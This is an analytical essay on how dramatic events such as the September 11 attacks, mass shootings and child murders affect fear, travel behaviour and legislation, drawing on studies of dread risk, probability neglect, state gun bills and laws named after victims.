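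In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, Gigerenzer (2006) extended the count to a full year. His baseline for each month was the average number of fatal crashes in that month from 1996 to 2000, plus nine, because the first eight months of 2001 had averaged nine more than in those years. Every month from October 2001 to September 2002 exceeded this baseline. The excess totaled 1,505 fatal crashes, or 1,595 deaths at 1.06 deaths per crash. That is about six times his count of 256 passengers killed on the four flights.

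To check that people were driving more, Gigerenzer compared the miles driven with those in the same months a year earlier. He expected the largest increase on rural interstate highways, which carry much of the long-distance traffic.

| Period | Change in miles driven, all roads | Change in miles driven, rural interstates |
|---|---|---|
| January–August 2001 | +0.9% | +1.0% |
| October–December 2001 | +2.8% | +5.2% |
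| January–March 2002 | +3.1% | +3.7% |
| April–September 2002 | +2.9% | +2.2% |
| October 2002–March 2003 | +0.5% | −0.2% |

The theory fits the first three months well but the later months less well. From April 2002, driving grew more slowly on rural interstates than on roads in general. Yet as this shift toward long-distance driving faded, the excess of fatal crashes remained high, averaging 132 a month from January to September 2002, compared with 106 a month in late 2001. Gigerenzer acknowledged that his figure is an estimate and that he could not rule out every other explanation.

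*Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, a reply to the 2004 paper, raises another difficulty. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring what individuals did from population totals. National figures can show that flying fell and road deaths rose, but not that the people who died would otherwise have flown.

More detailed studies only partly explained why road deaths rose after the attacks. The economists Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009) found that deaths rose more among drivers outside their home state, which suggests longer trips, but that the rise in deaths was larger than the extra driving could explain. Su and colleagues (2009) found that deaths rose only in the Northeast, and suggested that stress had made people near New York drive worse. But deaths also rose in many Midwestern states, and driving increased most where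 there were more miles of major highway per resident. Driving instead of flying and driving worse under stress could both have contributed.

After bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for about two months. López-Rousseau (2005), in *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk*, found that road deaths did not rise and highway traffic fell. Spain had good public transport, decades of experience with terrorism and fewer cars per person than the United States.

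*Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) found that Londoners used the Underground less and cycled more after the bombings of July 2005. Over six months there were 214 more cyclist casualties than expected, a rise of 15.4%, but no detectable increase in car accidents. In all three countries, fear seems to have turned people away from the form of transport that was attacked, but whether that led to more injuries depended on how they travelled instead.

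Some Americans therefore probably died because they avoided flying, but the figure of 1,595 is too uncertain to treat as a count of them. Some travellers may also have driven to avoid the new airport queues rather than out of fear.

### Paying to avoid a shock

In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) describes people who admit that the risk of flying is tiny but refuse to fly because they don't want to spend the journey in fear. He distinguishes this from availability because someone who neglects probability may know the chance of an attack.

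His main evidence comes from Rottenstreich and Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked some people to imagine an experiment with some chance of a painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid taking part. Others imagined a chance of losing $20. Each person considered a single probability, such as 1% or 99%.

Sunstein then ran his own survey on arsenic in drinking water, an issue American regulators were debating at the time. He asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk of one in a million or one in 100,000. Half of the groups read a plain question, and the others read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful".

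| Harm | Price at lower probability | Price at higher probability | Increase in probability | Increase in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 (median) | $1 at 1% | $18 at 99% | 99-fold | 18-fold |
| Electric shock (median) | $7 at 1% | $10 at 99% | 99-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Cancer, plain description (mean) | $71.25 at 1 in 1,000,000 | $194.44 at 1 in 100,000 | 10-fold | 2.7-fold |
| Cancer, vivid description (mean) | $132.95 at 1 in 1,000,000 | $241.30 at 1 in 100,000 | 10-fold | 1.8-fold |

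The expected loss from a 1% chance of losing $20 is 20 cents, and from a 99% chance it is $19.80. The prices people would pay to avoid the cash loss rose clearly with the odds, though not in strict proportion, while the prices for avoiding the shock barely changed. If people who would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock valued risk in proportion to its probability, they would pay nearly $700 to avoid a 99% chance.

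The arsenic survey is weaker evidence that emotion causes the neglect. As Sunstein acknowledges, the difference between the plain and vivid versions was not statistically significant. It was also small in dollars, since the tenfold rise in risk added $123 to the average price in the plain version and $108 in the vivid one. The survey does show that the students gave too little attention to probability whichever version they read, because across all the groups, ten times the risk only about doubled the price.

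People may neglect probability even without emotion. In an insurance study that Sunstein cites, people offered about the same premium for risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million. Few people understand intuitively what such numbers mean, especially when they see only one.

Other studies do suggest that strong feelings play a role. One compared reactions to radiation from nuclear waste, which tends to cause outrage, with reactions to radiation from radon, a naturally occurring gas that tends not to. The difference in outrage affected people's sense of threat and their intention to act almost as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk did. In another study, people offered to pay more for flight insurance that covered only terrorism than for flight insurance that covered death from any cause.

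### Which experiment failed to replicate

Rottenstreich and Hsee also tested hope. They asked 40 people to choose between a kiss from their favourite film star and $50. When the prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss, but 70% did when the chance of winning was only 1%. The kiss seemed to keep more of its appeal at long odds than the money did, which is consistent with people paying less attention to probability when an outcome stirs their emotions.

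Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) put this choice to 7,218 people in *Many Labs 2*, a project that repeated 28 psychological findings in 36 countries and territories. This time 51% chose the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely. The difference was small and in the opposite direction from the original, with a standardised effect size of −0.08 compared with 0.74.

Klein and colleagues repeated only the kiss experiment, not the electric shock experiment, the one that matters for fear. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* lists their project as the only replication of the paper and records it as failed, but that failure is evidence only about the kiss experiment.

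The failure still weakens the broader theory, which was supposed to cover pleasant outcomes as well as frightening ones. It is also a reason for caution about the shock result, which comes from the same paper and which no large project has confirmed. Later experiments offer some support for the idea that feared outcomes reduce attention to probability. For example, people choosing between medicines with unpleasant side effects paid less attention to probabilities than people choosing between sums of money. The idea is plausible, but the prices of $7 and $10 don't reliably measure the size of the effect.

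### The laws of autumn 2001

Congress first aided the airlines with an act of 22 September, which gave them $5 billion in compensation and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees, and also set up a fund for victims. The USA PATRIOT Act of 26 October expanded the government's surveillance powers. The main aviation law was the Aviation and Transportation Security Act, which President George W. Bush signed on 19 November.

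Before the attacks, airlines hired private companies to screen passengers. The House of Representatives initially wanted to keep private screeners and put them under federal supervision, but the Senate had voted 100 to 0 for a bill that made most screeners federal employees. The final act largely followed the Senate bill and created the Transportation Security Administration to run the system. It also required stronger cockpit doors, expanded the force of armed air marshals on flights, and ordered airports to check all hold luggage for explosives by the end of 2002.

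Parts of this programme were older than the attacks, as Kingdon's account would predict. In 1997 a White House commission under Vice President Al Gore had called for more explosives detectors and better screeners. Checking hold luggage addressed an earlier disaster, the suitcase bomb that destroyed a Pan Am jet over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988 and killed 270 people. Stronger cockpit doors directly addressed the method used in 2001, when the hijackers took over the cockpits and put no bombs in the hold.

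Sunstein argues that fear is a harm in itself and can lead people to take wasteful precautions, so a measure that calms the public may be worthwhile even if it prevents few attacks. Visible security could also have saved lives on the roads if it persuaded frightened travellers to fly again instead of driving. But checks on hold luggage seem to have discouraged flying. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007) compared airports that introduced the checks at different times and estimated that the checks reduced passenger numbers by about 6%, and some of the people who didn't fly presumably drove.

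### Doors, marshals and the cost of a life saved

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart asked in 2008 whether the new measures were worth their cost. They assumed that without extra security an attack on the scale of September 11 would happen once a decade, killing an average of 300 people a year. They then judged how much of that risk each measure removed.

Stronger cockpit doors cost about $40 million a year. Mueller and Stewart judged that these removed a sixth of the risk, which would save 50 lives a year at $800,000 each. Air marshals cost about $900 million a year, and Mueller and Stewart judged that they removed a sixtieth of the risk, which would save five lives a year at $180 million each. American regulators at the time generally accepted costs of $1 million to $10 million per life saved. The doors cost less than that range, while the marshals cost 18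 times the top of it.

The shares of risk are judgments, but the gap is wide enough that even large errors in them would not close it. The marshals would have to save 90 lives a year to bring the cost below $10 million per life. For that to happen, they would have to remove 30% of the risk, or attacks would have to be 18 times as frequent as Mueller and Stewart assumed. Their calculation leaves out damage to property and the economy, and including it would make both measures look better.

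In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011) they applied a similar method to all the extra American spending on homeland security, about $75 billion a year. Instead of estimating how often attacks would occur, they asked how many there would have to be for the spending to break even:

attacks needed per year = annual cost ÷ (loss per attack × share of the risk removed)

They considered a car bomb in Times Square that would cause $100 million of damage, and assumed that the new spending removed 45% of the risk. The answer was 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day. The result depends heavily on the size of the attack. For an attack costing $200 billion, roughly the scale of September 11, the same formula gives 0.83 attacks a year, or five every six years.

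### Terrorists adapt

Defenders of the spending reply that the past frequency of attacks is a poor guide to future risk, because terrorists adapt to security. In December 2001 a passenger tried to detonate explosives hidden in his shoe. In 2006 the British police broke up a plot to use liquid explosives, and in 2009 a man carried a bomb onto a flight in his underwear. Each method exploited a gap in the screening of the time. A period with few attacks may also mean that security is working.

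The simple benchmark for learning from accidents, the number of past accidents divided by years of experience, doesn't work for terrorism because it assumes a steady underlying rate. One successful innovation by terrorists could raise that rate.

In *A False Sense of Insecurity?*, Mueller (2004) argued that people draw the wrong lesson from extreme events, which often turn out to be aberrations and not the start of a trend. He observed that no terrorist attack other than September 11 had killed more than 329 people. That record was a weaker guide than it looked, since Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people in Israel in October 2023. But that attack did not involve aircraft, so it does not show that airliners needed more protection.

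The break-even calculation addresses part of the objection because it doesn't rely on how often attacks happened in the past. Anyone who favours the spending then has to explain why they expect so many attacks, or such large ones. Some may answer that nobody can know. Sunstein accepts that when people can't assign probabilities to outcomes, they might do well to focus on the worst case. On that view, focusing on the worst that terrorists could do doesn't always mean ignoring the odds.

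But adaptation can also reduce the value of security. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found in 1993 that metal detectors at airports had cut hijackings but that other kinds of hostage-taking had increased. If attackers switched methods, the detectors saved fewer lives than the fall in hijackings suggests. Adaptation is therefore a stronger argument for police work that can uncover a plot whatever the weapon or target than for screening that looks for the method used last time.

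## Mass shootings and state gun laws

Mass shootings allow a better test of whether vivid events produce laws than the attacks of September 2001 do. Nobody can say for certain what Congress would have done that autumn without the attacks, because there is no unaffected Congress to compare it with. Mass shootings happen often and in unpredictable places, and the states make most American gun law. After a shooting in one state, researchers can use the other 49 legislatures to estimate what that state would have done otherwise.

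In other countries, single shootings have led to sweeping bans. Britain banned private handguns after a gunman killed 16 children and a teacher at Dunblane in 1996. Australia outlawed most semi-automatic rifles after 35 people died at Port Arthur the same year. Gun laws also change a good deal after shootings in the United States, although Americans often complain that nothing changes. The new laws are often not the kind that supporters of gun control want.

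### Comparing states before and after a shooting

*The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) examines 20,409 state gun bills introduced from 1990 to 2014, of which 3,199 became law. It matches them with 169 mass shootings. The study counts only shootings that killed at least four people besides the gunman, including at least three who were not his relatives or partners, and that were unconnected with gangs, drugs or other crime.

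Their method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose legislators in one state introduce 16 gun bills in the year before a shooting and 20 in the year after, while the number in other states rises from 16 to 18. Two of the four extra bills reflect whatever was happening across the country, and the other two are the estimated effect of the shooting. The researchers applied this reasoning to all the shootings at once with a model of this form:

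expected bills = exp(state + year + state trend + *β* × shooting + other factors)

The state term accounts for lasting differences between states, such as Texas and Massachusetts, and the year term accounts for national changes. "Shooting" is 1 if the state had a mass shooting in the previous year and 0 if it did not, so a shooting multiplies the expected number of bills by exp(*β*). For example, a *β* of 0.14 means 15% more bills.

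The comparison assumes that gun legislation in the affected states would have followed the same path as elsewhere without the shootings, and that nothing else caused both the shootings and the change in legislation. Nobody can prove either assumption, but Luca and colleagues looked for evidence against them. Of 32 economic, demographic and policy variables, only unemployment predicted where shootings happened, and high unemployment went with fewer gun bills. They also assigned imaginary shootings at random to states and years that had none, and found no effect.

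The method can't detect a national reaction. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. If the shooting led legislators in all 50 states to introduce bills, the model would attribute the increase to the year rather than the shooting. The estimates may therefore be too low.

### More bills, out of proportion to the deaths

In the year after a mass shooting, legislators introduced 15% more gun bills, or about 2.4 more in an average state. Each additional death raised the number of bills by 2.3%. Only about one in six of the bills in the data became law, so most of the extra ones probably did not.

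Mass shootings caused 940 of the 856,897 gun deaths from 1989 to 2014, or about one in 900, according to slides on the same study by Poliquin, Luca and Malhotra. More than half of all gun deaths in that period were suicides. Yet the researchers estimated that one death in a mass shooting prompts as many bills as about 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides.

That figure is uncertain because the estimated effect of ordinary homicides was so close to zero that a small change in it would greatly alter the ratio. But even at the top of that estimate's 95% range, one mass-shooting death would still have about 14 times the effect of one ordinary homicide death. The victims of ordinary homicides also differ from those of mass shootings, which may explain part of the gap.

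If legislators were simply learning about the risk, one more mass shooting should barely change their estimates, by the simple benchmark for learning from accidents. The country had 169 mass shootings in 26 years across 50 states, or 0.130 per state per year, and another one in the next state-year would raise that rate to 0.131. A state that looked only at its own short record would revise its estimate more, but it would have little reason to ignore the other 49 states.

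Attention is a more likely explanation. The researchers added up the gun-related coverage on three national evening news programmes in the ten days after each shooting. Each additional hour of coverage was associated with a 13% increase in bills. But the deadliest shootings also receive the most coverage, so the researchers can't separate the effect of the news from that of the deaths.

### The party in power decides the direction

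Luca and colleagues paid people to read summaries of all 3,199 new laws without knowing the state, the year or the purpose of the study. Two readers classified each law as tightening gun restrictions, loosening them, both, neither or unclear. They agreed only about half the time. But when both chose "tightening" or both chose "loosening", their answer matched the researchers' own reading more than 90% of the time, so the researchers used only those laws, 37% of the total.

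Republican legislatures introduced 48% more gun bills in the year after a shooting, while the 11% rise under Democrats could have been chance. The gap was starker for laws that loosened restrictions, which roughly doubled under Republicans. The coefficients in the slides by Poliquin and colleagues convert to these percentages:

| Laws enacted in the year after a shooting | Estimated change | 95% range |
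|---|---|---|
| Loosening, Republican legislature | +123% | +34% to +270% |
| Loosening, Democratic legislature | −22% | −63% to +68% |
| Tightening, Republican legislature | 0% | −37% to +59% |
| Tightening, Democratic legislature | +1% | −24% to +33% |

The increase in loosening laws under Republicans is clear, but its size is uncertain. The readers agreed on less than one tightening or loosening law per state per year, so a doubling may mean only about one more law. The evidence that shootings don't lead to stricter laws is weaker, because the figures are also consistent with a one-third increase in stricter laws under Democrats.

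A shooting therefore seems to put guns on the agenda, like Birkland's focusing events, while the majority party decides what to do about them. Many Republicans sincerely see looser laws as a remedy. After a gunman killed ten people at Santa Fe High School in Texas in 2018, the state expanded a programme that trains teachers to carry weapons. One Republican legislator said that "what stops people with guns is other people with guns".

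Organisation may also matter. During the period studied, gun-control groups had less than a tenth as many members as the National Rifle Association, the main gun-rights lobby, and opponents of gun control were more likely to write letters and donate money. Opponents may therefore have been better prepared to use the public attention that followed a shooting. Luca and colleagues think a shooting may break a deadlock and allow changes that one side already wanted. They don't conclude that legislators overreacted.

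After shootings that killed ten or more people, both Republican and Democratic legislatures passed significantly more laws tightening restrictions, which complicates the partisan pattern. This finding is uncertain because it rests on only 11 cases, each covering one state in one year. It is still relevant, since several of the best-known shootings since then have also killed at least ten people.

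### Do shootings change voters' minds?

If mass shootings led gun owners and Republicans to support stricter gun laws, legislators of both parties would have a reason to pass them. Researchers disagree about whether shootings change these groups' views.

The political scientists Newman and Hartman (2019) compared a 2010 survey of about 55,000 Americans with the locations of 125 earlier shootings in *Mass Shootings and Public Support for Gun Control*. People who lived closer to a shooting were more likely to favour stricter gun control, whichever party they supported. But people near a shooting may differ from others in ways that a single survey can't capture, so Newman and Hartman also followed people interviewed in both 2010 and 2012. Those who had a shooting nearby between the two interviews were more likely to move towards supporting stricter gun control.

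David Barney and Brian Schaffner reanalysed the repeat interviews and found that shootings had an average effect close to zero on support for gun control. Tufts Now's *Why Mass Shootings Don't Lead to Gun Control* (2019) summarises their conclusion that Democrats became more supportive after a shooting and Republicans less so.

Newman and Hartman (2019) replied in *Accounting for Pre-Treatment Exposure in Panel Data*. They admitted that they had mistakenly counted some shootings that took place after the interviews, but argued that Barney and Schaffner had made a different mistake. Of the 2,592 people those two counted as newly exposed, 70% had already lived within 100 miles of another mass shooting in the previous ten years. If a first shooting changes someone's mind, a second may have little further effect.

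The argument is reasonable, but the new results depend heavily on which people are excluded. When Newman and Hartman excluded people exposed in the previous five years, a nearby shooting raised the odds of favouring stricter gun control by 27%, which was statistically significant only by a lenient standard. When they excluded people exposed in the previous ten years, the increase fell to 5% and was not significant, even though this removed only about 150 more people from the exposed group. Neither side has shown a large, lasting shift among voters of both parties.

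*Sticking to One's Guns* (Yousaf, 2021) found that Republicans lost 1.7 percentage points of the vote in counties with a mass shooting. Campaign contributions may offset some of that loss. *School Shootings and the Strategic Contributions of Gun Policy PACs* found that in districts with a fatal school shooting, committees that fund pro-gun candidates for Congress increased their contributions by 31%, while gun-safety committees increased theirs by 20%. Neither type of committee changed its contributions significantly after mass shootings in general.

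### Do they change legislators' votes?

A shooting in a politician's own district should affect that politician most. Chen and Kappelman (2026), in *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, tested this using votes by 14,585 state legislators from 2011 to 2022. They used ratings by the Giffords Law Center, a gun-control group, to decide which bills would strengthen or weaken gun laws. They then scored each legislator yearly on how often he or she supported restrictions compared with colleagues.

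The study covered 53 shootings and 90 legislators whose districts they struck. On average the legislators' scores did not change, and the data rule out an average shift of more than about a fifth of the normal spread between legislators. Neither party's legislators shifted detectably. The result was the same for school shootings and for shootings with nine or more deaths. The researchers also found no change in the scores of whoever represented the district later, so voters were not replacing their legislators with people who had different views on guns.

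Five California legislators described the pressures they faced after shootings in their districts. One, a Republican, said party leaders had warned that each tweet about gun control would cost $1 million in the next election. Chen and Kappelman could not confirm the threat, but they found that the legislator first tweeted about a gun bill 181 days after the shooting.

Most of John McKinney's sharp shift towards gun restriction probably came before the Sandy Hook shooting. McKinney, the Republican who represented the area in Connecticut's senate, helped to pass a strict gun law in 2013, which made Sandy Hook seem like an exception. But almost all of the change in his score appears in the figure for 2012, and the shooting happened on 14 December of that year. Shifts as large were also common among legislators with no shooting in their district.

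These results are compatible with the rise in bills and laws. Legislators can keep their opinions and still vote on more gun bills, and a Republican majority that has always favoured looser laws will pass more of them once the subject is on the agenda. But the scores might not show a change if most of a legislature moved in the same direction at once, because the researchers measured legislators against colleagues in the same state and year, then linked the scores to a general scale of ideology.

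### Parkland and the red-flag laws

On 14 February 2018 a gunman killed 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida. As the gun-control group Everytown (2018) noted, Governor Rick Scott signed a law 23 days later that raised the minimum age for buying any gun to 21 and banned bump stocks, devices that make a semi-automatic rifle fire faster. Republicans controlled both houses of the legislature and the governorship, so looser laws would have fit the usual pattern. The votes were close, at 20 to 18 in the senate and 67 to 50 in the house.

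The act also created a red-flag law, which lets a court order that guns be taken temporarily from someone who seems dangerous. In Florida only the police can request an order, but many states also let relatives request one. The idea was relevant to Parkland because people had warned the authorities about the gunman. It had also been worked out before the shooting, as Kingdon would expect. Connecticut passed the first red-flag law in 1999, after an accountant at the state lottery shot four people, according to Ballotpedia's *Extreme risk protection order laws by state*. Five states had these laws before 2018, and eight more adopted them that year.

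Whether a state adopted a red-flag law depended heavily on party. Ballotpedia (2023) counted 21 states with such laws by mid-2023. When the laws passed, Democrats fully controlled 13 of those states, seven had divided government, and only Florida was under full Republican control. In Vermont, a state with some of the loosest gun laws in the country, a Republican governor signed a red-flag law that a Democratic legislature had passed, and Pew reported a heated backlash from gun owners. Six states under full Republican control, including Texas and Tennessee, have passed laws to block or restrict red-flag orders.

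Even in Florida, the Parkland shooting contributed to both stricter and looser gun laws under the same party. The legislature loosened its rules in 2019 by passing a law that allowed teachers to carry guns in school.

The balance between the two sides also changed after 2014, when Luca and colleagues' data end. The Sandy Hook shooting led to the founding of Everytown, which gave gun control a well-funded national lobby. In 2020, states passed 42 laws that tightened gun restrictions and 14 that loosened them, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Odd History of Gun Legislation Following Mass Shootings*. Republicans' advantage in using mass shootings to pass gun laws may therefore partly reflect the period studied.

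### Congress after Uvalde

In May 2022 a racist gunman killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Ten days later another gunman killed 19 children and two adults at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 25 June President Joe Biden signed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, the first major federal gun-safety law in nearly 30 years (Michigan Public, 2022).

Democrats controlled Congress and the presidency in 2022, which fits the partisan pattern. But they had also held the Senate and the presidency after Sandy Hook, when a bill to extend background checks won 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 needed to end debate. In 2022, 15 Republican senators joined the Democrats, according to Fram's *Congress has just passed the most significant gun violence bill in decades* (2022). The modest law that won their votes expanded background checks on buyers under 21 and provided $11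 billion for mental health services, according to Ballotpedia's *Bipartisan Safer Communities Act of 2022*. Both gunmen were 18, so the checks at least addressed something the two attacks had in common.

### Maine and Minnesota

After a gunman killed 18 people in Lewiston, Maine, in October 2023, the deadliest shooting in the state's history, the Democratic legislature passed a package from Governor Janet Mills, also a Democrat, instead of a red-flag law. Maine already had a weaker "yellow flag" law, under which only the police could begin the process and had to take the person into custody for a mental health evaluation. Mills had negotiated that law with the state's main gun-rights group. Legislators of both parties usually deferred to the group, New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported.

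Voters then bypassed the legislature and approved a red-flag law by referendum in November 2025, two years after the shooting. About 63% voted in favour, as Whittle (2025) reported in *Maine voters approve red flag gun law after mass shooting*. A party label is evidently only a rough guide to what the politicians in charge want, and the public may want something different.

In Minnesota, an evenly divided house blocked a ban on semi-automatic weapons in 2026. In August 2025 a gunman had fired 116 rounds in under three minutes at a Catholic church in Minneapolis during a school mass, according to CBS News' *After mass shooting, Annunciation families urge U.S. Supreme Court to uphold bans*. He killed two children and injured more than two dozen others. The attack was too small for Luca and colleagues to have counted it as a mass shooting, but it led to the campaign for the ban. The Minnesota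 Gun Owners Caucus lists the ban's failure among its successes in *Our record* (2026).

In September 2026, Hoggard's *Minneapolis shooting renews push to expand Minnesota's red flag law* reported calls to strengthen the law after another mass shooting in the city. In November, Democrats won control of both houses and the governorship. The incoming speaker, Zack Stephenson, has promised to bring back the ban when the legislature meets on 12 January 2027, according to CBS News' *Incoming Minnesota House Speaker Zack Stephenson vows to revive semi-automatic weapons ban*. By then, more than 16 months will have passed since the church shooting. If the ban passes, the change of majority will probably be a bigger reason than the church shooting, which was not enough on its own in 2026.

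## Megan's Law and other laws named after victims

The murder of one child can unite American legislators, who tend to divide by party over mass shootings. In May 1996 the House of Representatives passed a law named after Megan Kanka, a seven-year-old from New Jersey, by 418 votes to none.

### From Hamilton Township to Congress

On 29 July 1994 Jesse Timmendequas lured Megan into his house, across the street from her own in Hamilton Township, and raped and murdered her. He had two earlier convictions for sexual offences, and two other convicted offenders lived with him. Megan's parents, Richard and Maureen Kanka, had not known about any of these convictions. They started a petition for a law requiring that residents be told when a convicted sex offender moved in, and more than 400,000 people signed it.

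Megan's name first appeared in a bill only 13 days after the murder (Fanarraga, 2020, *What's in a Name?*). The speaker of New Jersey's Assembly, who was running for the United States Senate, declared an emergency so that a package of bills could skip committee hearings. The Assembly passed the package within about a month of the murder, and Governor Christine Todd Whitman signed it on 31 October. It required released sex offenders to register with the police, who would tell schools about moderate-risk offenders and neighbours about high-risk ones.

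Washington State had already adopted community notification in 1990, after a released offender attacked a young boy. A federal act of September 1994, named after Jacob Wetterling, a boy abducted in Minnesota, pressed every state to set up a sex-offender register and allowed the police to release information from it to protect the public. The federal Megan's Law made such releases mandatory, mainly by changing "may" to "shall". The House passed it on 7 May 1996, the Senate followed two days later without a recorded vote, and President Bill Clinton signed it on 17 May.

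### The experiments on identified victims

The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that the death of a particular person stirs feelings that a statistical death does not. Psychologists later called this the identifiable-victim effect. The effect is hard to test because a name or photograph also reveals a victim's sex, age or race, and people may be responding to those details instead.

Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, avoided the problem by telling people nothing about who the victim was. They gave 76 students $10 each in tokens, then had them draw cards to decide which half would lose the money. Each student who kept the $10 could share it with one who had lost. Some drew the recipient's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards.

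In a second experiment, 234 people in Pittsburgh earned $5 for filling in a survey and then read a letter asking them to help Habitat for Humanity, a housing charity, build a home. The letter described four families without revealing which would get the house. In one version the charity had already chosen the family, and in the other it had yet to choose.

For *Sympathy and callousness* (2006), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic paid 121 people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 each and invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. Some saw a photograph of a little girl and read about her, while others read statistics about hunger in Africa. Half of each group first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics.

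| Appeal | Average gift to a chosen or identified victim | Average gift to an unchosen or statistical victim |
|---|---|---|
| Student who lost $10 | $3.42 | $2.12 |
| Family needing a home | $2.93 | $2.33 |
| Hunger in Africa, no lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| Hunger in Africa, after the lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 |

The lesson made people more consistent only by making them less generous to the girl. In a further experiment with 159 people, adding the statistics to her story cut the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43. If politics works the same way, a legislator who answers a grieving parent with statistics may weaken sympathy for that parent without creating any for the larger number of victims.

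Small and colleagues attributed the gap to sympathy, but in the experiment that included the lesson, people who read about the girl did not report significantly stronger feelings than those who read the statistics.

### The effect shrinks

Later research has weakened the evidence for these findings. Lee and Feeley pooled 41 results in 2016 and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, which accounts for 0.25% of the variation in how much people help. The three studies best able to detect an effect, including one with 12,802 participants, found almost none. The effect was more reliable when the appeal showed a photograph of a single poor child who bore little responsibility for being in need.

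When Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same literature and allowed for publication bias, the average fell to 0.002. They also repeated two experiments from the 2006 paper and found no effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* lists this as the paper's only replication and records it as a failure.

A second replication, in 2024, tested Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov's experimental finding that people were most willing to help when they saw one identified child. The researchers analysed responses from 1,835 of the 2,003 Americans who took part. Participants imagined that they had earned $5 and chose how much to give towards an expensive drug, either for one sick child or for eight. Some saw the children's names, ages and photographs. Neither the number of children nor the identifying details made a detectable difference. However, participants offered less when the children were Russian.

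Both replications asked about imaginary money, so participants gave up none of their own. In the second, many people offered the full $5, which left little room for an identified child to attract more. Those are fair reasons not to treat the effect as disproved, but other research also casts doubt on it. *The elusive power of the individual victim* reports no difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many in donations, volunteering or support for a policy. In *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, identified victims stirred stronger emotions but did not reliably increase donations. Identified victims probably move people, but the evidence that they make people give more is poor.

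### Does a name win support for a bill?

Researchers have recently begun to study approval of bills directly, rather than donations to charity. The psychologist Krystia Reed and colleagues ran three experiments for *The power of victim narrative* (2026). Petrova's *The psychological power of naming legislation after victims* (2026) describes the first, in which 112 students read a bill restricting solitary confinement for young offenders. About three-quarters of those who read only the bill approved of it, compared with all of those who also read about Rosemary, a teenager who killed herself after six weeks in solitary confinement. Part of the gap arose because some people who read only the bill thought it promoted solitary confinement.

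In the second experiment, 194 adults considered a bill requiring people on parole to wear drug and alcohol monitors. Support was about 60% without a victim's story and nearly 80% with one. The third experiment, with 365 students, varied the name and the story separately. The story raised support substantially, while the name alone had no significant effect.

*Driving Public Support* (2022), a survey of 1,000 American adults, appears to contradict this. The odds of strongly supporting a law against distracted driving were about 60% higher when it bore a victim's name. But the named versions also told how the victim died, so the story, rather than the name, may have raised support. The increase also appeared only for laws named after a Black woman, girl or boy. The survey took place in August 2020, and the nationwide protests at the time over the deaths of Black Americans may explain the pattern.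 An effect limited to Black victims can't explain most real named laws, because about three-quarters of the victims in Fanarraga's list of named federal laws were white.

Naming a law after a person can make it less popular. Sheppard, Moshirnia and Sullivan (2022), in *Do Law Titles Affect Their Favorability and Memorability?*, showed 524 adults three invented laws under different titles. Right-leaning participants rated a law protecting churches from pandemic closures about nine out of ten when its title formed the acronym "SPIRIT", but about six when it was called "Reverend Tim's Law". Left-leaning participants' ratings of the law varied little with its title.

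Together, the experiments suggest that a victim's story can win a bill some support and that naming the bill after the victim adds little. The experimental conditions also made it easy for a story to succeed, because participants judged a bill after reading about it once, whereas real voters may hear from opponents for months.

### Why named bills pass

Fanarraga studied 47 federal laws named after victims that Congress enacted between 1990 and 2019. For 26 of them, much the same bill had failed earlier without the name. This fits Kingdon's idea of a policy window, in which an event gives an existing proposal a chance to pass. Three of the proposals predated the tragedy. Ryan Haight, for example, died in 2001 at the age of 18 after overdosing on painkillers he had bought online, but the first bill to regulate online pharmacies dated from 1999.

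Fanarraga looked only at named bills that became law, so the count does not show that names help bills pass. Measuring any advantage would also require knowing how many named bills failed. Most bills fail, and many succeed only after several attempts, whatever their title. Several bills bearing Haight's name failed in Congress before one passed in 2008.

Campaigning by families is a more convincing explanation for these laws than the use of victims' names. In 71% of Fanarraga's cases, the victims or their relatives had campaigned for legislation. John Walsh, whose six-year-old son Adam was abducted and murdered in 1981, helped found a national centre for missing children and presented a television programme about wanted criminals. Twenty-five years after Adam's death, Congress named a major sex-offender law after him. Bereaved parents also campaigned for the rear-view camera law, which is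 named after a boy who died, and bereaved parents have since testified at hearings on AI chatbots.

The timing fits persistent campaigning by families better than a burst of public sympathy. On average, almost five years passed between the event and the first bill to use the victim's name, so the 13 days in Megan's case were exceptional. Even without the law named after Emmett Till, whom white men murdered in 1955, the average is 3.7 years. But nobody has compared these families with equally determined ones who got no law, and more than a quarter of cases involved no family campaign.

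Legislators may also support these laws because they are afraid to vote no. *Driving Public Support* quotes the scholar Jennifer Wood's view that questioning Megan's Law would have made legislators look "in league with predatory pedophiles". Such fear could explain a vote of 418 to 0, but so could sincere agreement. Opponents may still be able to slow named bills, since a doubtful committee chair can delay a bill without voting against it. Fanarraga found that named bills took an average of 286 days from introduction to enactment, compared with 213 for all laws.

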